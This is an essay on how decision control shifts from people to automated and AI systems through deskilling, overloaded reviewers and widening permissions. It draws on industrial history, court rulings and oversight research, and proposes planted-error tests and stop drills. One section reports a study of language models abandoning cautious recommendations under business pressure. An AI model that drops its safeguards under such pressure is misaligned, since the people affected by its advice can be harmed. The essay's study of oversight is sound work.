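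It isn't clear how much the retirements mattered. E&E News' *Colonial fights charges of ‘ad hoc’ response to pipeline hack* reports that federal regulators accused Colonial of being unprepared for manual operation and said this had worsened the shortage. A lawyer for the company called the suggestion "inappropriate and incorrect". No AI was involved, but the case shows that a company can have a working off switch and still feel that it has little choice about switching back on.

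*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and several partners, warns operators of essential services that heavy reliance on AI may cause their staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. It recommends keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and setting thresholds for when the plant should do so. It also advises limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved.

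Conventional automation is a more reliable fallback than human skill because written rules don't fade with disuse, but they do go out of date. Luo and colleagues mention that chillers clog, sensors drift and engineers modify controllers. Rules that nobody has run for five years may therefore no longer suit the plant. Their test happened to avoid this problem because the old rules had to run the building every other day. A firm could keep some of that benefit cheaply by using the rules one day in 20. This would give up a twentieth of the savings, which for the better of the two sites is less than 1% of the energy bill.

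A plant that can be stopped safely and cheaply may need no other fallback. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown in such cases, and training people for a manual operation that nobody will ever need would be a waste. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop safely. Colonial was in between, because the pipeline could be stopped safely but at great expense to everyone else.

### When forgetting transfers control

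Google's 2018 change wasn't a silent transfer under the four-part test. People left the choice of settings open, the software made it, and operators were unlikely to examine new settings every five minutes. But the company had authorised all of this, so the change doesn't meet the fourth condition. The same is true of Yokkaichi in 2022 and, as far as the companies' announcements show, of Fadhili and Borouge.

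Decisions at Yokkaichi could still transfer silently to the AI, without any change to the AI itself, if operators lose their skill at adjusting the two valves. When Yokogawa's interviewer asked about the risks, the plant's staff said that if things went wrong they could simply stop the AI and go back to the ordinary control system. But that system had never managed the valves by itself, so operators had adjusted them by hand. Going back to it would therefore depend on the operators' skill, which they had plenty of in 2022.

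Now suppose it is 2036, the last of those operators has retired, and nobody has practised since. The valves move as before, the limits are the same, and the switch is still on the wall. But the third condition now holds much more strongly, because nobody on the shift could do better than the AI even if they saw it making a mistake. The managers who approved the AI believed that people could take over. That stopped being true at some point as the operators retired, and nobody decided that it should or recorded the change. This is a silent transfer, even though the AI hasn't changed.

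A manager who buys a system because veteran operators are retiring, by contrast, knows the skill is leaving and may reasonably judge that a good AI with novice operators is safer than novices alone. If the manager also accepts that nobody will be able to take over from the AI, the transfer of decisions is open, even if it is risky. But a manager can easily approve the system without considering whether anyone could take over, especially when the supplier promises that novices will perform like veterans.

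As a second fallback, the staff at Yokkaichi plan to go straight back to their current AI model if the new one they are building doesn't work. This is sensible protection against a bad update, but it wouldn't help if both models depended on the same broken sensor. Going back to the old model would also give the operators no practice with the valves.

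## When control passes to owners, engineers and suppliers instead

The AI at Yokkaichi moves the valves, but managers wanted the steam savings, Yokogawa's engineers built the system to find them, and the plant's owner keeps the money. A sceptic could say that the operators lost control of the valves to these people, not to the AI. On this view, automation moves control from workers to whoever sets the objective, and talk of machines gaining autonomy mainly helps those people hide their role.

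### The master behind the machine

Harry Braverman, who had been a metalworker during the Depression (Jacobin, *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital*, 2025), made the classic version of this argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. He argued that firms separate the planning of work from the doing of it and move the planning to an office. Machines help because managers can control them from a distance. Even a device as crude as the moving assembly line lets whoever sets its speed set the pace of everyone who works on it.

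Splitting a job also makes it cheaper, because the firm pays for skill only where it needs it. If a skilled machinist takes ten hours at £20 an hour, the job costs £200. The same job costs £116 if a planner does the thinking in two hours at £18 an hour and an unskilled operator minds the machine for the other eight at £10. Replacing skilled work with simpler work in this way is called deskilling.

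Braverman's main example was numerical control, in which a metal-cutting machine follows coded instructions on a tape. Three people replaced the machinist. One planned every cut, another punched the plan onto the tape, and a third looked after the machine. In a survey Braverman quotes, training someone to make the same parts on a conventional machine cost about 12 times as much. The technology didn't require this split. Machinists already knew most of what a programmer needed to know, and Braverman saw no practical reason why they couldn't do the whole job.

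Braverman thought it was a mistake to say that machines dominate workers, because a "master" controls the machines. In the paint chain, the owner dismissed eight supervisors, saved their wages and can replace the software next week, so the owner, not the software, gained from the change.

Jacobin points out that Braverman thought it too simple to say that capitalism pushes workers into steadily simpler jobs, although people often reduce his work to that claim. His argument about who gains control doesn't depend on it, since a manager can take over the planning of a job that remains quite difficult.

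### Two ways to automate a machinist

Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, found that firms had another option. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few smaller companies developed "record-playback". A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its own movements on magnetic tape, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at General Electric, based his novel *Player Piano* on record-playback.

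Numerical control starts from the engineer's drawing instead. A programmer turns the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The firm can therefore produce the tape without a machinist, whereas record-playback puts the machinist's skill on the tape.

Record-playback needed no programmers or computers and would have suited small workshops, but manufacturers barely tried to sell it. Noble gives several reasons. The US Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback couldn't cut. The Air Force also spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories.

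Noble puts most weight on a further reason, that managers wanted control. One person who saw General Electric's demonstration asked for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management". Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why machine operators couldn't write the simpler programs. They answered that operators wouldn't understand the programming language, though Noble had often seen operators reading the tapes. Eventually one of the two admitted that managers didn't want operators to write programs.

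This is good evidence of what some managers wanted, but it doesn't show that their wishes determined the outcome. Record-playback might have failed even if every manager had trusted the machinists, because the Air Force was paying for its rival and asking for parts that record-playback couldn't make. Noble acknowledges the other causes and says he stresses control because most accounts leave it out.

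### What happened on the shop floor

The managers didn't get everything they had paid for. Tools wear down, drills wander and rough castings vary, so somebody had to keep correcting the machine. Firms that put unskilled people on the new machines soon found they needed skilled ones.

The operators also had a dial that changed the cutting speed, and in many workshops they set it to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130% of the speed they wanted, which gave 91% of that speed when the dial was at 70%. Other managers locked the dials and then had trouble getting usable parts.

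A locked speed dial doesn't fit Braverman's account well, because the machinist lost a decision without the manager gaining it. The office chose the speed without knowing that one casting was harder than the last. The machinist could tell, but could no longer slow the tool down. So the machine cut at the programmed speed, although nobody had judged that speed to be right for that piece of metal.

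Firms could also use the same technology in opposite ways. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs, so a machine with a programming fault on the night shift would probably stand idle until morning. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had the same types of machine, but its operators routinely rewrote the programs to suit themselves. The operators belonged to a powerful union that had won a say over new technology.

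Some critics thought Noble had looked at the wrong firms. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a tooling company, wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where experienced machinists planned and made the cuts. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's later book on the subject, replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines. Kuttner's figure was therefore probably too high, but the description of small workshops may still have been accurate.

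In 1986 Kelley, a management researcher, re-examined case studies from several countries and found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little sign of a general rise in skill. The outcome seemed to depend on factors such as industrial relations, the form of the technology and how the firm had previously organised work. This counts against the idea that automation always deskills, but it supports Braverman's deeper point, because if the same machine leaves control with the office in Lynn but with the workers in Kongsberg, people are deciding where control goes.

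### "The computer decided"

Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* makes a similar argument about modern software. If you ask a social network executive whether the next version will reduce revenue, they will explain in detail how the company predicts, monitors and tunes the system. Yet social networks often suggest that nobody can say why a user saw a particular post. The essay concludes that the system's behaviour "has been approved and intended by someone", and calls "the computer decided" a fallacy.

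Local bankers, for example, used to decide who got a loan, and could make an exception for an applicant who seemed reliable. Credit scores with a fixed cut-off ended most of that discretion. The authority moved to the bank's underwriting department, which sets the policy, while the computer only does the calculations. This may be fairer, since the bankers' exceptions often went to the well-connected.

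The essay's other main example is harder to classify. In early 2021, Stanford's hospitals used a formula to decide which staff got the first COVID-19 vaccines. It gave much more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of catching the virus, so senior staff came ahead of the younger nurses and doctors who were treating patients. The first group included only five of the 1,300 residents (doctors still in training). When someone raised this with the team in charge, a review added two more residents to the list but did not remove hundreds of senior staff who were working from home.

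It's quite possible that nobody had decided residents should wait. The team chose the weights, perhaps without thinking about residents, and the weights led to the wait much as the reordering rule led to 400 tins of white gloss. After the complaint, though, the team knew what the formula did and kept nearly all of it. From then on, residents were waiting because people had chosen to make them wait, and blaming the algorithm would have been misleading.

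### Labour that moves out of sight

A company that appears to have removed human labour has sometimes only shifted it elsewhere. In *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, Rani and Williams (2026), who work for the International Labour Organization but were giving their own views, describe the people behind AI systems at every stage. Before a language model reaches the public, workers clean its training data, write examples of good answers and rank the answers it produces. Others label pedestrians and road signs in the images used to train driverless cars. Much of this work goes to countries such as India and Kenya. Kenyan data workers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 earned about $1.10 an hour.

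These workers also make unlisted decisions. Rani and Williams report that they often have to choose a label even when the right one is unclear, and that some content moderators must finish a task every 50 seconds. A worker may therefore have less than a minute to decide whether a joke is hate speech, and a model trained on that answer may repeat the judgement many thousands of times. The judgement is partly the worker's, but the worker doesn't control what the model does with it and will probably never find out.

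Driverless cars also depend on remote workers while they are on the road. Suppose a car stops behind a parked lorry and its software can't determine whether it is safe to cross the line and go round. A worker in an office looks through the car's cameras and tells it to go. Part of the driver's job, including the decision about the lorry, has moved to that office. The software still handles emergency braking, because a remote worker would be too slow.

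How much the remote worker decides depends on how many cars they look after. If each car needs three minutes of help every two hours, a worker with 20 cars is busy half the time, and a worker with 40 is busy all the time. A company that wants 80 cars per worker has to halve the requests for help, and one way is to let the software settle more of the doubtful cases. If engineers test this change and someone senior approves it, the company has delegated those decisions openly. But somebody might adjust a threshold to shorten the queue without asking which decisions the remote workers would no longer make.

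So the number of drivers a company has dismissed overstates how much control has passed to software. But a system can depend on a lot of human labour without being under human control. Thousands of people may have helped to train a car that brakes without input from any of them. Rani and Williams themselves mention that some AI systems are so complex that even the companies that designed them can't fully explain how they work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone intended everything those systems do.

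### What the supplier decides

A firm that rents an AI model can write its instructions and decide how staff use it, but the supplier has already trained it. Taejin Park's *Behavioural feasible set* tries to measure how much that training limits the firm. It tests four models on 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either continuing production while monitoring the contamination or halting production.

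Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a financial crisis, strong competition, and a reminder of the duty to shareholders. A "switch" meant that a model went from mostly choosing the cautious option to mostly choosing the commercial one. Two of the models were versions of the same small Llama model from Meta, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and one from after.

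| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Switches under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Park treats training as a limit on how far instructions can shift a model's choices. Suppose a model picks the cautious option with probability p, where p is at least a half. Bringing it to an even split requires a shift of at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. This minimum is 0.51 for a model that picks the cautious option 90% of the time and 1.61, about three times as large, for one that picks it 99% of the time.

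GPT switched far more often than Claude under identical pressure, so the choice of supplier matters. I am less convinced by the comparison between the two Llamas. The untrained one chose the cautious option 49% of the time overall, so it may have been answering almost at random, which would make it "switch" easily. Park also concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but the experiment tried only brief statements of pressure, and a real firm would supply much more detail. Some of the resistance to switching is also welcome, because looming bankruptcy isn't a good reason to take chances with contaminated food.

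In a second test, the two Llamas ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as how to cut costs. Before the training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. It still treated the groups about as unequally, but it favoured different ones. If the paint chain asked such a model which costs to cut, the advice would reflect priorities that nobody at the chain had chosen and that could change when the supplier updated the model. Park sensibly recommends repeating the tests after each update.

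Park describes these priorities as the supplier's choice, but the experiment shows only that the training caused them. Perhaps someone at Meta decided that customers should come before shareholders. It seems at least as likely that the workers who wrote and ranked the answers liked helpful, considerate ones, and that the new priorities were a by-product. This would be like the paint shop's "accept substitutes" setting on a much larger scale, because the supplier's training sets priorities for thousands of firms, possibly without anyone at the supplier having considered them.

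### Who gets the blame

Blame is a poor guide to who has control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and found that people may blame someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

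The cases in the newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car. Airline pilots are especially exposed to blame. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that American regulations make them responsible for the aircraft, and that courts have consistently upheld this even when the pilots had only partial control.

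In the paint chain, the last supervisor has 900 orders to approve and time to check 90. When the 400 tins arrive, the log shows that the supervisor approved them, so the owner gives the supervisor a warning. The owner created the impossible workload but doesn't appear in the log. The owner may even find it worth paying a supervisor who can't really supervise, because the supervisor then takes the blame.

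Elish's argument gives the sceptics some of their best evidence, because "the operator should have noticed" protects owners and designers just as well as "the computer decided" does. But if the supervisor couldn't have checked the order for 400 tins and the owner never saw it, the owner didn't necessarily decide to buy them, even though blaming the owner is probably fair.

### Control over aims and control over cases

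The best reply to Braverman is to accept most of what he says. Owners choose the objective, keep the profits and can usually replace the system, but they often can't foresee or check its individual choices. Control is then split between people, who decide what the system is for, and the system, which decides particular cases.

The social network's executive, for example, can correctly predict how a new version will affect revenue without knowing what any one user will see, because the prediction is about the average of millions of choices. Similarly, the paint chain's owner may be content to know that about 18 of the day's 900 orders will be wrong, without knowing which 18.

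Braverman could answer that this is all the control an owner needs, since a casino controls its roulette table without deciding where the ball lands. That argument is convincing about profits, and it's a good reason to hold the owner responsible. It is less convincing for the customer whose house is now two shades of Sandstone, who cares about one order and not about the average. Nobody made the decision on that order, even though somebody chose to run a business that leaves such orders unchecked.

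Which account fits a given system depends on who can predict what it will do, who can change it, and who can stop it in time. An underwriting department with a simple credit score can work out the result for any applicant, move the cut-off, and hold a loan before the money goes out. Here the sceptics are right, and control has passed from the banker to the department. At Knight Capital, by contrast, the owners had every right to control the router but didn't control it that morning. Nobody predicted what it would do, the engineers' attempt to change it made things worse, and nobody stopped it until the loss was enormous.

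With a rented AI agent, these powers may be split among several people. The supplier, who can retrain the model, never sees the paint order. The supervisor sees it but can't retrain the model, and the owner can cancel the contract but learns about the order three weeks later. If none of them has both the knowledge and the power to intervene in time, the software determines the order, even though together they could have prevented the mistake.

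Ordering at Amazon is generally closer to Braverman's picture, because managers set targets for automation and discouraged overrides. The case of the 58,000 colours is closer to the split picture, because the managers had chosen the aim but didn't know how misspelled names affected the forecasts.

### Handing over decisions openly

People can also hand decisions to AI openly, and on a much larger scale than a paint chain. Suppose a government proposed letting an AI system decide every planning application. Voters and councils could object, demand conditions or try to block the plan. Braverman would probably have asked who would train the system, since some of the power would go to them.

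People don't debate silent transfers in this way, because they tend to come with ordinary changes such as new reordering software. The owner of the paint chain could speak against the government's plan at a public meeting and dismiss eight of the nine supervisors the same day.

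## How to tell who decides, and how people can keep the decision

To find out how much control the software gained when the eight supervisors left, the owner of the paint chain needs cases where the right answer is already known, or where the last supervisor and the software would choose differently. The owner can't tell from the approval log, which shows only that the supervisor approved nearly everything.

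### Planted errors

The override rate depends both on how often the software is wrong and on how many of its errors the supervisor catches. Suppose the supervisor reviews 1,000 draft orders and overrides 10 that are wrong, a rate of 1%. If those were the only errors, the supervisor caught them all. If the software got 50 orders wrong, the other 40 went out.

Setting a minimum override rate wouldn't help much. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes some European and British guidance warning that regulators should treat decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a supervisor can meet an override quota by rejecting good orders.

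Suppose the owner also hides 20 planted errors among the drafts, such as a large order for a colour that hardly sells, and the supervisor catches 4. If the supervisor catches real errors at the same 20% rate, and all 10 overrides were correct, the software made about 50 real errors and 40 of them went out. This estimate is rough because there were only 20 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, which would mean between about 13 and 165 missed errors, with more than half missed even at the highest rate.

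The supervisor is exercising some judgement, though. They reject only 1% of ordinary drafts, whereas someone rejecting drafts at random would have to reject about a fifth of all drafts to catch as many planted errors. The override rate is therefore useful only alongside the catch rate.

Security staff who screen X-ray images already work with planted errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes software that adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells staff whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends using planted errors more widely. The paint chain could do so as long as no planted order reached the supplier, though the chain's supervisor may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of mistake.

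Repeating the test would show whether the catch rate changes over time. If it fell from 60% in January to 20% in June, and nobody had decided that the supervisor should check less, that would be good evidence of a silent transfer.

### Who wins a disagreement

The owner can also pick 200 orders at random and ask the supervisor to write each one before seeing the software's draft. Suppose the two differ on 60 orders. After seeing the drafts, the supervisor keeps the original choice on 6 and switches to the software's on 54, so the software's choice stands in 90% of disagreements. The owner can't use the other 140 orders to tell who decides, because the supervisor and the software chose the same thing.

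The software had real authority over those 54 orders, even if later sales show that it was right about 50 of them and that the supervisor was therefore wise to switch.

High agreement with a system's recommendations is hard to interpret unless we know what people would have decided without it. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If officers working without it would have reached the same assessment 90% of the time, it may have changed few assessments, but if they would have done so only 60% of the time, it changed at least a third.

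Because people rely less on software when they decide first, the supervisor may decide more independently during the test than on an ordinary day. To avoid this, the owner could hide the drafts for one random group of orders, show them as usual for another, and compare the results. In either test, writing 200 orders from scratch would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each.

### Switching the system off on purpose

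Besides planting errors to test whether a person would step in, testers can run a stop drill to test whether they could. Someone tells the staff, without warning, to stop the system, then records how long it takes to stop, whether the process is safe afterwards, and how well the staff run it by hand.

At five minutes an order, the paint chain's supervisor could write 96 orders in an eight-hour day, but the shops need 900. The chain would discover that it can turn the software off, but that it can then place only about a tenth of its orders. A one-day drill might do little harm, because most shops can wait a day for paint, but after a week without the software many shelves would be empty. Longer drills are therefore more informative, and they also give staff the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

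The EDPS suggests simulated anomalies and short questions about imagined situations. These would test whether operators are paying attention, but not whether they can run the process. The EDPS doesn't go as far as recommending stop drills.

### When a score counts as a decision

Courts face the same problem when an organisation says that a person made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a general right to avoid fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret this article in 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

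The CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores. The CJEU held that if a score plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, as the German court had pointed out, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything, and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

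The bank had the formal authority to lend, but the CJEU looked at what settled the outcome in practice. The court also attributed the decision to SCHUFA, not to its formula, which fits the view that control passes to suppliers. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a CJEU press release, explains that such scoring is prohibited in principle, but that the German court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception, so the ruling did not ban credit scores.

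"Almost all cases" was enough here, but other cases will be closer. A bank might argue that its staff would have refused the same people without the score, and a blind comparison would be a good way to test this. The right protects people only from decisions that significantly affect them, so it wouldn't cover an order for paint. It could also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process.

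### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with human control mainly through system design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies someone from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

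Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 will cover systems on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

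An older system could go through a silent transfer and still keep that exemption. A system can gain effective autonomy without any change to its design if its overseers stop checking or forget how to do the job themselves.

The paint chain's last supervisor could arguably have every ability on Article 14's list and still have 900 orders to approve, because the chain sets the workload, not the software provider. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. But the Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists its other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record keeping and accuracy.

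### Oversight that exists on paper

The EDPS gives several examples of reviewers who had the right to disagree but little chance to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many sent them out without reviewing them properly because managers' targets rewarded volume.

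The EDPS recommends regular external audits and giving reviewers enough time, training and protection from blame. It also discusses having a second person check important decisions. If two reviewers each catch 20% of errors independently, together they catch 36%, for twice the wages. Catching 90% would take 11 such reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved something may also look less carefully, so the EDPS suggests the two could work without seeing each other's answers.

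Reviewing a sample of decisions takes less work, but it usually happens after the decisions have taken effect. It can show that a system is making mistakes without helping the people whose cases weren't sampled. The EDPS concludes that regulators and firms urgently need standard ways to measure how well oversight works. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be a sensible first measure.

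### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green doubts that better reviewing can fix most rules on human oversight of government algorithms. He surveyed 41 such policies. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, a restriction an agency can get around by adding someone to click "approve". Fourteen relied on human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

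The evidence Green reviews suggests that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. American judges, for example, often override software that assesses defendants, frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green's larger worry is false assurance, because an agency that would otherwise have to defend a doubtful algorithm can say that a person makes the final decision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS to inform sentences but not to determine them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's concerns about its accuracy and fairness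 still apply.

He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that people can actually oversee it. They would have to test the oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the overseeing. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. This open decision would help with the fourth condition of the four-part test, because somebody entitled to grant the authority would have considered whether to grant it.

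Defenders of case-by-case review can reply that no report written in advance covers every case, for the same reason that no contract does. Staff at the child-protection hotline caught many wrong scores because they had information from the caller that the software didn't use. Defenders can also cite an argument about justice that Green takes from the philosopher Reuben Binns: decisions that depend on ethics and context require human judgement of the individual case. A benefits officer who considers a claimant's bereavement is doing something valuable even if a formula would make fewer errors on average.

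Green accepts part of this. He doesn't want agencies simply to remove human oversight, and he thinks better training and design could improve it. The remaining dispute is mostly about the burden of proof. Green would assume that oversight fails until an agency shows that it works, whereas most of the policies he surveyed are based on the opposite assumption. Green's assumption seems right for large numbers of routine approvals, given how few planted errors people catch. The defenders' case is stronger where reviewers have information that the system lacks.

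The overseer's job also matters. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein objects to treating all oversight as the same, and distinguishes people who make the final decision, people who operate a system and people who serve as an input to a supply chain. So evidence about judges may not apply to the operators of a chemical plant.

### Which remedy for which problem

A remedy works only if it addresses the particular way control is passing from people to machines. For example, nine attentive supervisors couldn't have read Knight's 1,500 trades a second, and a limit on order size wouldn't help an operator who has forgotten how to run a distillation column.

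| How control moves | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts too fast | Hard limits | Good actions blocked and some savings lost |
| Reviewers have too much to check | Smaller spans of control | Wages |
| Permissions widen gradually | Recorded grants of authority | Managers' time and slower improvements |
| Nobody can take over | Retained staff who practise | Wages, and savings lost during manual running |

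The American market access rule requires hard limits, and Google's cooling system has two sets of them. The paint chain could hold any order above 100 tins until somebody counts the stock. If this delayed four genuine orders a day and each delay lost £10, the limit would cost £40 a day and pay for itself by preventing one £1,500 mistake every 37 days. But it wouldn't have stopped the wrong shade of Sandstone, because the number of tins was right.

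Smaller spans are expensive. If a supervisor costs £250 a day, rehiring all eight would cost £2,000 a day and recover the £1,728 that their checks were worth. The chain would pay a net £272 a day for people to check 720 more orders, or about 38p an order. That might be worthwhile for orders of medicine but not for orders of paint.

A record of authority should state what the software may decide, who allowed it, within what limits and until when. If the cooling engineers in the earlier example had kept one, they could have seen that many small changes had more than tripled the range of combinations open to the AI. If each approval takes five days and a typical change would save £100 a day, keeping the record costs £500 in delayed savings per change. The record can't list decisions that nobody has noticed, so the firm should also require unfamiliar cases to be held for a person to decide. Even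 that may fail, because systems don't reliably detect when a case is outside their competence, as the EDPS warns.

Keeping two people who can order by hand would cost £500 a day, a quarter of the wages the chain saved, or less if they also did other useful work. Together they could write 192 orders a day, so the chain would also have to decide which shops to supply first.

After seeing these prices, the owner might reasonably choose to let the software settle small orders for white gloss. The owner could record that decision, limit the number of tins and stop asking the supervisor to approve those orders. The chain would keep its savings, and the supervisor would have more time for orders where a person's judgement is worth paying for.
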